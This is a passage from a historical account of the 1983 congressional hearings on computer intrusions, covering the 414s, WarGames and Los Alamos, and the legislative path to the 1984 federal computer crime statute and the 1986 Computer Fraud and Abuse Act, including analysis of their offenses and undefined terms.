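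Jimmy McClary, who was in charge of operational security at Los Alamos, testified after Patrick. He admitted that the intruders had used the password given in the manual from the manufacturer, Digital Equipment Corporation, and that nobody had changed it when the system was installed. He called this "disappointing" but did not think it excused the intruders, and he compared an intrusion to "a joyride in a stolen car". He wanted the law to protect information as it protects material property and to make intruders pay for the damage and costs they caused. He also thought the intruder's intent should count, since the law already dealt well with people who trespassed on land by accident.

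Glickman was amazed to hear that there was no sure way to find out whether somebody had sabotaged a computer. McClary explained that two of the biggest problems in the field were verifying that a machine was running the program its owner had written and that nobody had altered the hardware. Albert Gore of Tennessee suggested that somebody in the laboratory's parking lot might use a receiver to pick up the radio waves a computer gives off and reconstruct what it was doing. McClary replied that federal agencies had to use specially approved equipment for classified work to prevent this. A good password would not have protected against sabotage or this kind of eavesdropping, and neither threat was limited to teenagers.

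Donn Parker of SRI International had told the 1982 hearing about an "epidemic" of juvenile hackers, and he repeated the word to Time. He was now less worried about their skill than about how they spread. He cited an estimate that American homes had about 600,000 computers, 120,000 to 180,000 of them with modems. Older hackers taught younger ones, and some advised them to hack before they were old enough to be tried as adults. He also objected to reporters who treated hackers as the "Robin Hoods of the Information Age".

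But Parker's list of the largest computer crimes he knew of had no hackers on it. It included a bank embezzlement of $21.3 million and a securities fraud of $53 million, both from 1981, and an inventory fraud of $67 million from 1982. He even counted an airliner crash that killed 257 people, which he blamed on criminal negligence in programming the navigation computer.

Goodfellow, his colleague at SRI, defended hackers in general. As a teenager in 1973, he had broken into a commercial computer network, and the company that caught him had hired him for the summer to fix the holes he had found. He advised organizations to befriend intruders who wanted to learn, although he had no patience with vandals. He was equally critical of the computers' owners. One of the 414s' targets reportedly had an account with the name "test" and the password "test", which Goodfellow likened to leaving the key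 in the front door with the welcome mat out. He said most break-ins so far had not been the high-technology feats that the media portrayed.

Goodfellow's remedies, like Patrick's, were cheap. He thought computers should require sensible passwords, store them in encrypted form, record failed login attempts, and hang up after a few failures. He also wanted explicit federal and state criminal laws for owners who wished to prosecute. The committee's report credits Parker with this last recommendation, in almost exactly the words of Goodfellow's prepared testimony. The two men testified together and may have shared a draft, or the committee's staff may have confused them.

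William Carney of New York, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, concluded that the government did not need to spend an enormous amount of money or write many new rules. He thought "a little common sense by the user" might be the best protection, and that alerting the public might be the greatest service the government could provide. Wyden, who had joined the session, wondered whether basic computer courses should include some ethics.

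### The agencies and the FBI

The FBI kept raiding young hackers during the hearings. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Buff to 'Favorite Felon'*, agents with a search warrant came to the family home of a hacker named Landreth in Poway, California, on 13 October. He faced a wire fraud charge because no federal law covered computer break-ins. Education Week (1983) reported that month that hackers had done "substantial" damage to an electronic mail service run by a division of the telephone company GTE.

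Four days after the search in Poway, Glickman held his second session. The first witness was Joseph Wright, deputy director of the Office of Management and Budget, which was supposed to oversee computer security in the civilian agencies. Wright admitted that his office had reviewed the agencies' security plans only once. He could not say how many computer security specialists worked for him. A recent presidential council had found few cases of computer fraud in federal programs, but Wright suspected that the agencies had missed many.

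Warren Reed testified next for GAO. In his written testimony, *Telecommunications Security and Privacy* (1983), GAO warned that agencies could lose more data as they moved more records onto computers. It had also found a gap in the wiretapping law. A 1968 statute defined interception as acquiring a message "by the ear", so GAO concluded that anyone could tap a line carrying computer data without violating that statute. The hackers in the headlines, however, had logged in to computers rather than tapped lines.

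Glickman asked Floyd Clarke of the FBI, who had polled the bureau's field offices for the 1982 hearing, whether "mere unauthorized access" to somebody else's computer was a crime under current law. "Not necessarily," Clarke replied. He said access would not be a federal crime if the intruder did no damage and acquired no information. Glickman asked whether the cost of getting a system back to normal counted as damage. Clarke said Congress would need to look at the definition of damage and at the idea of trespassing in a computer.

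The 1982 hearing had left that question open, and the chairman could now ask it about an actual case, Patrick's. Nelson's new bill and its Senate counterpart, by Paul Trible of Virginia, still required fraud, theft or something similar, so it is doubtful that either would have covered Patrick.

A draft of Clarke's testimony survives in a White House file, Roberts's *Computer Crime* (1983). John Roberts, a lawyer in the White House counsel's office and later Chief Justice, read it three days before the hearing and had no objections. Clarke wrote that the FBI had noticed "no dramatic increase" in computer crime, though its ability to track such crime was limited. The FBI had had no significant problems prosecuting the cases it found under existing laws such as the wire fraud statute. Clarke supported the pending bills "in principle" and mainly wanted Congress to settle whether a computer program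 was property and whether simply entering a system was trespass. Intruders usually argued that there had been no security and that they had meant no harm. Clarke answered that a stranger who wanders into an unlocked house and rummages through the closets can still be guilty of trespassing.

According to the same draft, most computer crimes the FBI investigated involved people who had abused their permission to use the computer. But none of the five cases Clarke described was of that kind. In 1979 a computer information company in New York altered a Californian competitor's records, causing an estimated loss of $7.5 million. In 1980 middle school children in New York used their school's computer to enter more than 20 others and destroyed a Canadian firm's inventory and billing figures. A former employee of the Federal Reserve Bank tried to keep reading its data after taking a private job.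 An intruder in Virginia copied credit information on more than 80 people and used it to make purchases. The fifth case, still awaiting prosecution, was in "the Mid-West" and evidently involved the 414s.

In 1980, the children in New York did most of what the 414s would do in 1983, but there was no popular film then to compare them with. Clarke noted only that their age had affected the prosecution.

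The gap Glickman had found was in federal law, but Clarke counted 21 states with computer crime statutes, and Murphy wrote that Wisconsin's specifically prohibited unauthorized access. Federal prosecutors eventually charged three of the 414s, including Winslow, under a provision against harassing telephone calls. Winslow received a $500 fine and two years' probation, during which he could not own a modem.

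### Willis Ware and the Senate

Willis Ware, who had advised the writers of *WarGames*, was the first witness on 24 October. He told the subcommittee that security staff in defense had to defend against the full technical resources of other major powers, but that they also investigated employees before trusting them. Businesses, he said, faced little technical threat for the moment. Their "big threat is people within the system themselves", yet some corporations did essentially nothing to check whether people in sensitive positions were trustworthy. Ware expected sophisticated attacks to matter more once companies had dealt with the threat from employees and the simple technical threats.

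Ware counted guessed passwords among the simple threats. Most computers let a caller try to log in any number of times, so an intruder could program a small computer to try words and combinations of letters until one worked. Ware saw no reason not to disconnect a caller after three or five failures, as Goodfellow also advised. Another of his examples was a night-shift operator who copies a sensitive file and then restarts the machine as though it had crashed, leaving no record.

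Ware also warned that electronic mail put privacy at risk even without intruders. Mail systems were starting to hold a great deal of information about people, and the law did not make clear who owned it or who could search it. He knew of a federal agency whose internal investigators had arranged for a complete printout of employees' electronic mail.

Robert Morris of Bell Laboratories told the subcommittee that he too could not tell whether "mere intrusion" into a computer was a crime. Jack Hancock of Wells Fargo Bank wanted an independent agency to certify security products, because a new product seemed to come onto the market every week and no bank could test them all.

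The Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's Subcommittee on Oversight of Government Management held hearings on the next two days. The printed record, the U.S. Senate's *Computer security in the federal government and the private sector* (1983), is 504 pages long. On the second day, GAO's witnesses repeated much of what they had told Glickman. The summary of GAO's *Computer Security in the Federal Government* (1983) lists shortfalls that auditors had found in the agencies and again calls the law on intercepted communications inadequate.

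### The report of April 1984

Glickman's subcommittee published its conclusions six months later. The report mentions *WarGames* in several places and retells the story of the "Joshua" account, but its findings are mostly about other things. The subcommittee complained that the media kept focusing on hackers while the greatest threat remained "personnel who are authorized to access" the computers. It recommended stricter clearance for federal employees who handled sensitive data, training that included the penalties for abuse, and warnings on the systems. It also encouraged private companies to consider clearing their employees.

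The evidence that insiders committed most computer crime was weaker than the finding's confident wording suggests. Ware based his view on Parker's files at SRI, which showed that authorized users had committed the great majority of the crimes. But Parker told the subcommittee that most of his 1,100 cases had come to light by accident, and he wondered how many of the really smart offenders had never been caught. Employers may also find it easier to identify a thief on their staff than a stranger who connects by telephone. The FBI said that most offenders were insiders but gave no count. The finding was probably right for large thefts of money, since embezzling from a bank requires the bank's trust, but nobody had usable figures for break-ins like those the 414s committed.

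The subcommittee acknowledged in a separate finding that the lack of reliable statistics contributed to "a misunderstanding of the problem" and got in the way of adequate safeguards. It asked the administration to set uniform standards for reporting computer crime and to make one office responsible for collecting the reports. Congress had heard the same complaint about missing data in 1982, and the data were still missing after a year of news coverage.

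The report's first recommendation was that Congress charter a national commission to study the threats to computers and the legal, technical and administrative remedies. The subcommittee argued that no single agency or congressional committee could deal with national security, privacy, crime and the safety of systems such as air traffic control all at once. Parker had been asking for a commission since 1982. He now wanted it to study "information crime", because computer technology changed so quickly that a concept tied to computers would soon be out of date. Hancock feared that a commission dominated by defense interests would neglect ordinary businesses. Ware also wanted the commission to consider new threats to privacy and the protection of intellectual property.

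The subcommittee did not ask Congress to make unauthorized access a crime in any of the report's nine sets of recommendations, although several witnesses had wanted such a law. The report lists the pending bills, including a later one by Wyden against accessing patients' medical records by telephone, which looks like a response to Sloan-Kettering. The subcommittee left the proposed commission to judge the merits of legal remedies, but Congress passed the 1984 Act six months later without waiting for a commission.

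A 1985 bill followed up more directly on the recommendation on training. It would have required federal agencies to train their staff in computer security. GAO reported in its statement on the bill, *Computer Security Research and Training Act of 1985, H.R. 2889* (1985), that only 2 of the 25 systems it had surveyed had a formal security training program.

### What the cameras picked up

Patrick explained plainly to the public how a break-in worked and how to prevent one, which the lawyers and statisticians of 1982 had not done. He could do so because he had no theory or employer to defend. Computer owners were already worried, and in August a security consultant had told Time that his telephone was "ringing off the hook". The hearings gave these owners inexpensive precautions that several witnesses agreed on.

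The attention to Patrick also drew interest away from the hearings' other subjects. A polite 17-year-old with a link to a hit film made a better story than a dishonest bank clerk or an official who had lost track of his agencies' security plans. The later retellings by Combs, Kalat and the Associated Press are all about Patrick and his friends, and none mentions the finding on insiders or the proposed commission. The focus on Patrick also made it easy to treat the break-ins as a matter for criminal law, although he had told the members that a changed password would have kept him out.

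Members of a science subcommittee showed a few minutes of *WarGames* at a 1983 hearing, three years before the CFAA passed. The Judiciary committees wrote the criminal law, although the House report on the 1984 bill also mentions the film. Many people now mistakenly believe that Congress screened *WarGames* while drafting the CFAA. Goldman and Vogt do not quite claim this, but they go almost directly from the clip to the law's passage, which makes the mistake easy to make.

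The Justice Department, by contrast, had not decided whether a computer crime law was desirable. On 10 November 1983, six weeks after Patrick's appearance, the House Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime considered a bill by William Hughes of New Jersey that covered both credit card fraud and computer fraud. In a draft statement for that hearing, which Roberts also reviewed, John Keeney of the Justice Department strongly supported the credit card provisions but asked the members to remove the computer provisions. He was not sure that anyone knew enough about the extent of the problem to say whether such a law was desirable.

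## How the hearings became the computer crime laws of 1984 and 1986

William Hughes, who chaired the House Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime, produced the criminal law that Glickman's subcommittee had not asked for. He held hearings on 29 September and 10 November 1983 and on 28 March 1984. The first took place three days after Neal Patrick's testimony. The record, published as the House Judiciary Committee's *Counterfeit Access Device and Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (1985), covers three bills. *Attacks on computers* (1984), a conference paper from the Los Alamos laboratory, counts six House bills on computer crime in 1983 alone.

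By the third hearing Hughes had a new bill, H.R. 5112. Tiki-Toki's *CFAA Timeline* dates it to 13 March 1984 and lists a provision that would have made it an offense to use a computer without authorization to carry out a fraud. Hughes followed it with H.R. 5616, which covered computers and "access devices", such as credit cards and account numbers. The House passed H.R. 5616 on 24 July 1984. The Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, House Report 98-894, has the same date, according to the legislative history in IPMall's *Comprehensive Crime Control Act of 1984* (1984). Members who had not followed the hearings therefore had little time to read its 28 pages before they voted.

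### What the House report took from the film

In its report, the House committee called *WarGames* a "realistic representation" of a personal computer's ability to dial other computers automatically and get into them. Podgor's encyclopedia entry, *Counterfeit Access Device and Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984*, quotes the report's passage on hackers who could get into both private and government computers, "sometimes with potentially serious results". The committee could not quantify computer crime, but it wrote that there was "every indication" of a substantial problem and that the potential for the future was "immense".

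The committee was right about the dialing. Lasker and Parkes had learned of the technique from a real hacker, and any home computer with a suitable modem could do it. But the sentence applies only to that part of the plot, not to whether a machine might start a war. It also fits the 414s poorly, since they had relied on a commercial network and standard passwords. The film could show the committee that a method worked but not how many people were using it, and on that question the committee knew no more than Edwards had in 1982.

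### Passage inside a spending bill

H.R. 5616 never became law as a separate bill. Senators Charles Mathias of Maryland and Patrick Leahy of Vermont thought one of the offenses in the House bill was much too broad. On the next-to-last day of the Congress, the Senate unanimously approved their amendment to narrow it, but the House adjourned without acting on the amendment. The two senators gave this account two years later, in their additional views in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* (Senate Report 99-432, 1986).

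Meanwhile Congress had put parts of the original House bill into a continuing resolution, a measure that keeps the government funded when the ordinary spending bills are not finished. The resolution included a 23-chapter crime package on subjects such as bail, sentencing, the insanity defense, hostage-taking and aircraft sabotage, with computer crime in chapter XXI. According to IPMall's history, the House agreed to the House and Senate negotiators' 420-page report on the whole measure on 10 October 1984, the date of the report. The Senate agreed on 11 October, and Reagan signed the measure on 12 October.

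The first federal computer crime law took effect with a provision that the Senate had just voted unanimously to change. Mathias and Leahy called this a "graphic lesson" in the shortcomings of legislating by rider (attaching a provision to an unrelated bill).

### The three offenses of 1984

The 1984 Act added a section to the federal criminal code, 18 U.S.C. 1030, with three computer offenses. Each required that the offender either knowingly access a computer without authorization or, having authorized access, use "the opportunity such access provides" for purposes the authorization did not cover.

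The first offense was obtaining classified information on defense or foreign relations, or restricted data on atomic energy, in this way, with intent or reason to believe that it would be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. This was a felony with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison.

The second protected financial privacy. It applied to anyone who obtained information from a bank's records on a customer or a credit bureau's file on a consumer. The offense was a misdemeanor, with a maximum sentence of one year for a first conviction and ten for a second.

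The third offense covered computers operated for the federal government and carried the same penalties as the second. Besides getting into the computer, the offender had to knowingly use, modify, destroy or disclose information in it, or prevent others from using the computer, and the conduct had to affect the computer's operation for the government. An exception covered people who had permission to use a computer and merely used it for something else, such as playing a game.

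The three provisions did very little for private companies, whose losses had been a main subject of the hearings since 1978. The break-in at Sloan-Kettering, the most alarming of 1983, would not have been an offense under any of them, because the hospital was neither a bank nor a credit bureau and its computer was not operated for the government.

The House passed a broader computer crime bill than the one Congress enacted in 1984. The House version, H.R. 5616, included two offenses that the final package omitted. One was computer fraud that brought in $5,000 or more within a year. The other was unauthorized access that gained the intruder, or cost the victim, at least $5,000. Both would have applied to private computers if the offense affected interstate commerce. With them, the Act would have been much closer to the general computer crime law that Ribicoff and Nelson had been proposing.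 *Computer Crimes* (Hatcher, McDannell and Ostfeld, 1999) describes the 1984 Act as "intentionally narrowly tailored", which is doubtful as a description of what the House wanted.

### Too narrow and too broad

John Keeney of the Justice Department told Hughes's subcommittee in November 1983 that the department was not sure a computer crime law was desirable. In a statement of 23 May 1985, Keeney (1985) complained that the new law was too weak, called the new section "seriously defective" and asked for a fresh start. He conceded that the administration might share the blame, because its own bill, S. 2940, had come too late for Congress to consider it in depth. Senator Strom Thurmond had introduced that bill on 9 August 1984, sixteen days after the House voted.

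Keeney objected to each of the three offenses. The first was largely redundant, since other statutes already set penalties at least as harsh for taking the same secrets. The second protected the bank records of individuals and of partnerships with up to five partners, but not those of corporations, and it left out tax returns and census data, which are just as private.

Keeney spent the most time on the third. In the department's view, a stranger should be guilty as soon as he got into a government computer, like somebody who climbs several security fences "just to look around a secret area on a military base". The 1984 Act required prosecutors to prove much more. Its wording suggested that the intruder had to affect the operation of the computer, which was hard enough to show. But Keeney pointed to a page of the House report according to which the intrusion had to affect the operation of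 the government, which hardly any intrusion would do.

Mathias and Leahy objected that the same offense was too broad. Taken literally, it made it a crime for an employee to disclose any information in a government computer if he had exceeded his authorization. That included records that the Freedom of Information Act required agencies to give to anyone who asked. Employees often did not know exactly what they were authorized to look up, so a careful one would refuse a request for records rather than risk prison. The senators also worried about the offense's effect on whistleblowers.

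These complaints are compatible because the offense depended on what a person did with the information after getting in. The law therefore didn't cover an intruder who only looked around, but it could cover an employee who passed on a document in good faith.

Lawyers outside the government were disappointed too. Joseph Tompkins had chaired an American Bar Association task force on computer crime. He and Mar called the new law "A Partial Answer to a Pervasive Problem" in the subtitle of *The 1984 Federal Computer Crime Statute* (Tompkins and Mar, 1986).

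### The second attempt, 1985 and 1986

Hughes responded with H.R. 1001, a bill that restored the two offenses dropped in 1984. In May 1985 his subcommittee heard testimony on it and on Nelson's latest bill, H.R. 930. Keeney opposed both. He thought the $5,000 threshold in Hughes's bill would protect a bank employee who took two or three cents a month from each of hundreds of accounts. The example was weaker than he made it sound, since three cents a month from 900 accounts would yield only $324 a year. He also feared that arguments about interstate commerce would confuse juries. Nelson's bill had no threshold, but it covered any computer that used a facility of interstate commerce, which Keeney said "may well go too far".

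The department wanted a fraud offense modeled on the mail and wire fraud statutes, a felony for destroying data, and a plain trespass offense covering computers that belonged to the government or to federally insured financial institutions. It also wanted courts to be able to confiscate the offender's computer. Keeney reasoned that judges would rarely send a young hacker to prison, but losing an expensive machine might well deter one.

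On 30 October 1985 the Senate Subcommittee on Criminal Law held its own hearing on two bills, one by Paul Trible and one that Thurmond had introduced for the Justice Department. The sponsors then settled their differences in private. On 10 April 1986 Trible and Hughes introduced identical bills in the two chambers. The House passed its version, H.R. 4718, by voice vote on 3 June. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved Trible's bill unanimously on 12 June and explained it in Senate Report 99-432, published in September.

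The Senate report uses the 414s as its example of hackers and does not mention *WarGames*. The 414s had reached the radiation records of 6,000 past and present patients at Sloan-Kettering and "had at their fingertips" the power to change the doses. The committee called this potentially life-threatening mischief, but left out the hospital's statement that therapists used the program to double-check their doses. The report also cites a Richmond newspaper's story about three "pirate bulletin boards" in Trible's state, Virginia, that carried instructions for breaking into Defense Department and Republican National Committee computers.

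The committee had better figures than Congress had seen in 1982, though they were still poor. The Bar Association's task force had surveyed about 1,000 companies and public agencies in 1984. Of the 283 that replied, more than half had been victims of computer crime, and more than a quarter had lost money, with total losses of between $145 million and $730 million over twelve months. Victims may have been more likely to reply, and the upper estimate is five times the lower one. The respondents wanted a federal law, but they thought that better protection by businesses would do more to prevent computer crime. The committee "strongly" agreed. It also hoped that education would end the idea that computer crimes were "glamorous, harmless pranks".

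The committee's report quotes Keeney's remark about the square peg and the round hole to show that prosecutors had needed a law "as long ago as 1983". The committee did not realize that Roger Olsen had already made the same remark for the Justice Department in September 1982.

After both chambers had agreed on the final text, Reagan signed the CFAA on 16 October 1986.

### What the CFAA changed

The CFAA replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the offenses covering financial records and government computers. In criminal law, a person can act knowingly without wanting the result if he is aware that it is practically certain to follow. The committee had in mind an employee who properly signs on to a terminal and then wanders into a file that is not his. A jury might decide that he had known this could happen. "Intentionally" meant that getting into the file had to be his "conscious objective".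 The committee still expected anyone who entered a file by mistake to leave at once, and thought that a person who deliberately stayed could be prosecuted.

The CFAA also replaced the long phrase about using an opportunity for other purposes with "exceeds authorized access", which means using one's access to a computer to obtain or alter information that one "is not entitled so to obtain or alter". The committee said it was only simplifying the language, but in the same document Mathias and Leahy welcomed the removal of one of the "murkier grounds of liability", under which the same search by the same employee might be lawful or criminal depending on its purpose. An employee who looked up a record he was entitled to see, but for a bad reason, still committed a crime if the new phrase only shortened the old rule, but not if Mathias and Leahy were right.

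Congress made the offense covering government computers the simple trespass that Keeney had asked for, but only for outsiders. A federal employee who opened the wrong file or used the wrong terminal in his own department could not be prosecuted under it, because the committee thought his superiors could deal with him. But a Labor Department employee who got into an FBI computer could be prosecuted as an outsider.

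U.S. Congress' *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* (1986), the text of the law as signed, adds three offenses:

- **Fraud.** A person commits a felony by accessing a computer without authorization, or exceeding authorized access, as part of a fraud and obtaining something of value. The maximum is five years for a first conviction.
- **Damage.** It is also a felony, with the same maximum, to access a computer without authorization and then alter or destroy information or keep authorized users out. The damage must either cost the victims $1,000 or more within a year or affect somebody's medical care.
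- **Password trafficking.** Passing on passwords with intent to defraud is a misdemeanor if it affects interstate or foreign commerce or if the password opens a government computer.

The committee rejected the Justice Department's proposal to model the computer fraud offense on the wire fraud statute. It feared that this would cover someone who used a computer only to add up the proceeds of a fraud, so it required the computer to be more directly involved in obtaining the property. It also refused to treat computer time as something stolen, because every intruder uses a little of it and every trespass would have become a felony. The proposal to confiscate computers was also dropped.

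The clause on medical care is based directly on the Sloan-Kettering break-in. Prosecutors need only show that the intruder potentially impaired a patient's care, not that anyone lost money or that a patient received the wrong treatment.

The law treated insiders leniently despite the many earlier warnings about them. Its fraud offense covered them, but its damage offense did not. Hatcher and colleagues point out that until Congress changed the damage provision in the 1990s, it did not apply to an employee who deliberately wrecked a computer he had permission to use.

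### Federal interest and the missing definitions

Some people had urged the Senate committee to write the broadest law it could, since not every state had a computer crime law. The committee preferred to leave most computer crime to the states, so it limited the fraud and damage offenses to any "Federal interest computer". This meant a computer used by the federal government or a financial institution, or one of two or more computers "used in committing the offense" that were not all in the same state.

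The last part of the definition, which resembles a clause in the administration's 1984 bill, covered more computers than the term "Federal interest computer" suggests. When a teenager in Milwaukee dialed into a hospital in New York, he was using computers in two states, which made the hospital's computer a Federal interest computer. It would not have been one if the hospital had been in Milwaukee. Federal law therefore protected a private company's computer against callers from other states but generally not against callers in the same state, which is close to the gap in the wire fraud statute that Olsen had described in 1982.

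The CFAA defines seven terms, including "computer" and "State", but not "access" or "authorization". Yet every offense except password trafficking involves accessing a computer, and all of them depend on a lack of authorization. The administration's S. 2940 had defined "access" to include communicating with a computer or making any use of its resources. Nobody in 1986 seems to have offered a definition of "authorization". Susan Nycum had warned in 1982 that many companies never told their staff what was allowed. The Senate committee responded by encouraging computer owners to issue "clear statements of the scope of authority". This gave owners considerable influence over what was a crime on their machines, since the law did not specify which of their rules counted.

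The definition of "exceeds authorized access" depends on the word "entitled", which is also undefined. Courts later had to decide what all these words meant. After nearly every English-speaking jurisdiction had passed a law on unauthorized access, Kerr (2003) observed that "no one seems to know what these new laws cover".

### The film and Los Alamos under both laws

David Lightman, the hero of *WarGames*, does three things that might be prosecuted under the 1984 or 1986 Act, and the 414s' computer break-in at Los Alamos is a fourth case. No court applied either Act to any of the four, so the answers below rest on the wording of the laws and the two committee reports.

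| | Before the 1984 Act | Under the 1984 Act | Under the CFAA of 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| David changes his school grades | No federal crime | No federal crime | No federal crime |
| David dials every number in Sunnyvale | No federal crime, if he pays for the calls | No new offense | Probably no new offense |
| David enters NORAD's computer and starts a game | Doubtful | Probably a misdemeanor | Probably a misdemeanor, possibly a felony |
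| Neal Patrick enters the Los Alamos computer | Doubtful | Doubtful | Almost certainly a misdemeanor, possibly a felony |

Changing the grades, the one thing David does in the film out of plain dishonesty, was a matter for Washington state both before and after the new federal laws. David and the school district's computer are both in Seattle, so no message crosses a state line and the wire fraud statute does not apply. The 1984 Act did not protect a school's computer. It is also not a Federal interest computer under the CFAA, because it does not belong to the government or a bank and David's computer is in the same state.

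David Lightman's calls in *WarGames* cross state lines, from Washington to California, but making a list of telephone numbers does not defraud anybody. The film hints that he avoids paying for the calls. If so, he is defrauding the telephone company by wire, which was a federal crime long before 1984. The 1984 Act did not cover the dialing, because he is not yet using the computers or taking information from them.

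The CFAA is less clear, partly because it does not define "access". A computer that answers a call has arguably been accessed, but David calls each number once and does no damage. The Senate committee discussed a case in which somebody programmed a computer to call a company's machines over and over. He never got in, but the company had to pay a network for the connections. The committee wanted the damage offense to cover such bills if they came to more than $1,000 in a year. The text is hard to read that way, because it requires the offender to access a computer without authorization and then to damage information or shut out authorized users, so a failed break-in might at most be an attempt.

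David's entry into NORAD's computer would have been awkward to prosecute in June 1983, because he deceives nobody for money and only wants to play. A case was still possible, since prosecutors charged hackers with wire fraud that year, including Landreth in California. The 1984 Act fits David much better. He knows he has no permission, and he uses information in a government computer when he starts the simulation. He also puts the government's nuclear forces on alert, which meets the requirement of affecting government operations more easily than almost any real intrusion could have.

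Under the CFAA, David's lawyer would have had one new argument, which is that David thought he had found a games company and so did not intend to enter a government computer. The argument would probably have failed, because the committee wanted to punish anyone who clearly intended to enter files "belonging to another" without permission, as David did. He might even have faced the felony of damaging data, given the cost of responding to an imaginary Soviet attack. That would have depended on whether the law required him to intend the damage or only the entry, which is unclear from its text.

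The Los Alamos intrusion, the best-known computer break-in of 1983, was "not necessarily" a federal crime under the law at the time, as Floyd Clarke of the FBI had told Glickman. It might not have been a crime under the 1984 Act either. The intruders modified information when they created the account named "Joshua", and the laboratory worked for the government. But prosecutors would also have had to show that the account affected the computer's operation for the government or, if a court followed the House report, the operation of the government itself.

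The CFAA removed most of that difficulty. If the computer was exclusively for the government's use, entering it without permission was enough for a misdemeanor. If others used it too, prosecutors had only to show that the intrusion affected the government's use of that computer. If the laboratory had spent more than $1,000 repairing the system, the "Joshua" account could have made the intrusion a felony.

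## How much of the law was due to the film

Ron Wyden of Oregon used *WarGames* to promote his bill to help small businesses protect their computers, but he did not get the idea from the film. On 14 July 1983 he told a House subcommittee that anyone who had seen it knew that "infiltration of computer systems is no game at all". The bill was introduced on 19 May, fifteen days before the film opened, according to the text printed with the hearing in the House Committee on Small Business's *Small Business Computer Crime Prevention Act* (1983).

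People who credit *WarGames* with the computer crime laws usually treat three claims as one: that the film put computer crime on Congress's agenda, that it made Congress act sooner, and that it influenced the wording of the law. Each could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

### Dating the bills

In its April 1984 report on computer security, the House Committee on Science and Technology listed nine pending bills. The exact date of introduction is hard to find for some of them, but Congress numbers bills in the order members introduce them. Two entries in the index of the Congressional Record, *Small Business* (1983) and *Computers* (1984), give the days when members discussed bills with neighboring numbers. For example, a member spoke about H.R. 1269 on 3 February 1983, so Bill Nelson must have introduced H.R. 1092 by then. The latest possible dates are firm, but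 the earliest are less certain because members sometimes waited before speaking about a bill.

| Bill and sponsor | Introduced | Compared with the film (3 June 1983) | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 1092, Nelson | By 3 February 1983 | Before | Fraud and damage by computer, based on Ribicoff's bill |
| H.R. 3075, Wyden | 19 May 1983 | Before | A task force and advice for small businesses |
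| H.R. 3570, Hughes | About mid-July 1983 | After | Credit card fraud and computer fraud |
| S. 1733, Trible | About 3 August 1983 | After | Senate version of H.R. 1092 |
| S. 1920, Tsongas | Between mid-September and mid-November 1983 | After | Senate version of H.R. 3075 |
| H.R. 4301, Coughlin | October or November 1983 | After | Three paragraphs with harsh penalties for computer abuse |
| H.R. 4384, Mica | October or November 1983 | After | H.R. 1092 plus a security research program |
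| S. 2270, Cohen | Between late January and late February 1984 | After | Fraud, damage and unauthorized use |
| H.R. 4954, Wyden | By 27 February 1984 | After | Unauthorized access to medical records |

Seven of the nine bills came after the film, but that count makes the film look more influential than it was. Trible and Tsongas introduced Senate versions of the two older House bills. Mica's bill incorporated Nelson's, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Computer Crime* (1986), a chapter in a study for Congress. Cohen's covered the same three groups of computers as Nelson's and treated the states' role the same way. So six of the nine bills either predate the film or closely follow a bill that does.

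That leaves three bills. Hughes's was mainly about credit cards, and Coughlin's was very short. Wyden's second bill made it a misdemeanor to get into somebody's medical records by telephone and a felony to tamper with them. No hospital appears in *WarGames*, so the Sloan-Kettering break-in probably prompted that bill.

Nelson's bill revived an earlier proposal. John Imlay, a software executive, had spoken for it before a Senate committee in 1978 and was writing letters about it again in 1983. The Computer History Museum keeps his statement and letters in one folder, Imlay's *H.R.1092* (1983).

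### Attention before and after June 1983

Congress first considered computer crime in 1975 and 1976, after several well-known frauds. The most famous was the Equity Funding scandal of 1973, in which an insurance company used a computer to generate $2.1 billion in fictitious policies. Even this early example of computer crime was misleading. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that the fraud was a pyramid scheme that needed no sophisticated use of a computer.

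By 1983 Congress also had a specialist on the subject, Louise Becker of the Congressional Research Service, which prepares background papers for members. The library record for Becker's *Computer crime and security* (1983) shows that the Service started this brief in April 1980 and updated it on 5 January 1983. A month later, four months before *WarGames* came out, she finished a 241-page survey of computer security. Dan Glickman, whose subcommittee showed the clip from the film that September, thanked her for her work on both the hearings and the report.

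Computer crime was on Congress's agenda before the film, but not high on it. In September 1982, Nelson's bill got a one-morning hearing attended by one subcommittee member. Something clearly drew members' attention in the summer of 1983. Between July 1983 and August 1984, congressional committees spent at least thirteen days on hearings about computer crime or computer security.

The film's effect is hard to separate from that of the 414s, but for ten weeks the film was in cinemas and the public had not yet heard of the group. Two of the nine bills, Hughes's on credit cards and Trible's copy of Nelson's, date from that period. Of the thirteen hearing days, only Wyden's in July fell within it, and the other twelve came after the 414s made the news. The chairman at Wyden's hearing, Thomas Luken of Ohio, said he was "somewhat skeptical" that anyone could yet define the crime and the remedy.

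Wyden's hearing does show how experts could use the film. Stephen Walker, who had started the Defense Department's computer security program in 1978, wrote to Luken on 9 July that *WarGames* should be "required viewing" for everyone responsible for protecting sensitive information. He called the parts about national security "very interesting fantasy" because, he said, people made all the essential decisions about using military force. But he said David's methods, finding computers by telephone and guessing passwords, were real, easy and not even new. He wanted computer users to concentrate on these routine parts of the story. The House Judiciary Committee made a similar distinction a year later when it praised the film's realism about dialing.

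Walker also did not treat the film as typical of computer crime, much of which he described as old-fashioned "sloppy bookkeeping" brought up to date. His example was a computer operator at a Pennsylvania state agency who stole more than $84,000 over two years, covering each theft with somebody else's deposit. He added that a loss of that size could ruin a small business.

State laws are a second test of the effect of publicity. According to Michalowski and Pfuhl's *Technology, property, and law* (1991), 48 states passed laws against unauthorized access to computerized information between 1975 and 1986, 30 of them between 1982 and 1985. Since that shorter period begins seventeen months before the film opened, these figures cannot show how many of the laws were due to the film.

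The FBI knew of 21 states with computer crime laws in October 1983. The Library Systems Newsletter's *States enact computer crime legislation* (1984) also listed 21 the following June. By late 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment counted 45, although three of them had only added data or computer services to their definitions of property. More states passed such laws in the two years after the FBI's count than in the eight years before it.

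This timing fits the idea that publicity mattered, but other things were changing too. Home computers were spreading quickly. State legislators could copy a bill instead of writing one, and many of the state and federal bills followed Ribicoff's. Congress passed a law in October 1984, which may have encouraged some of the later states.

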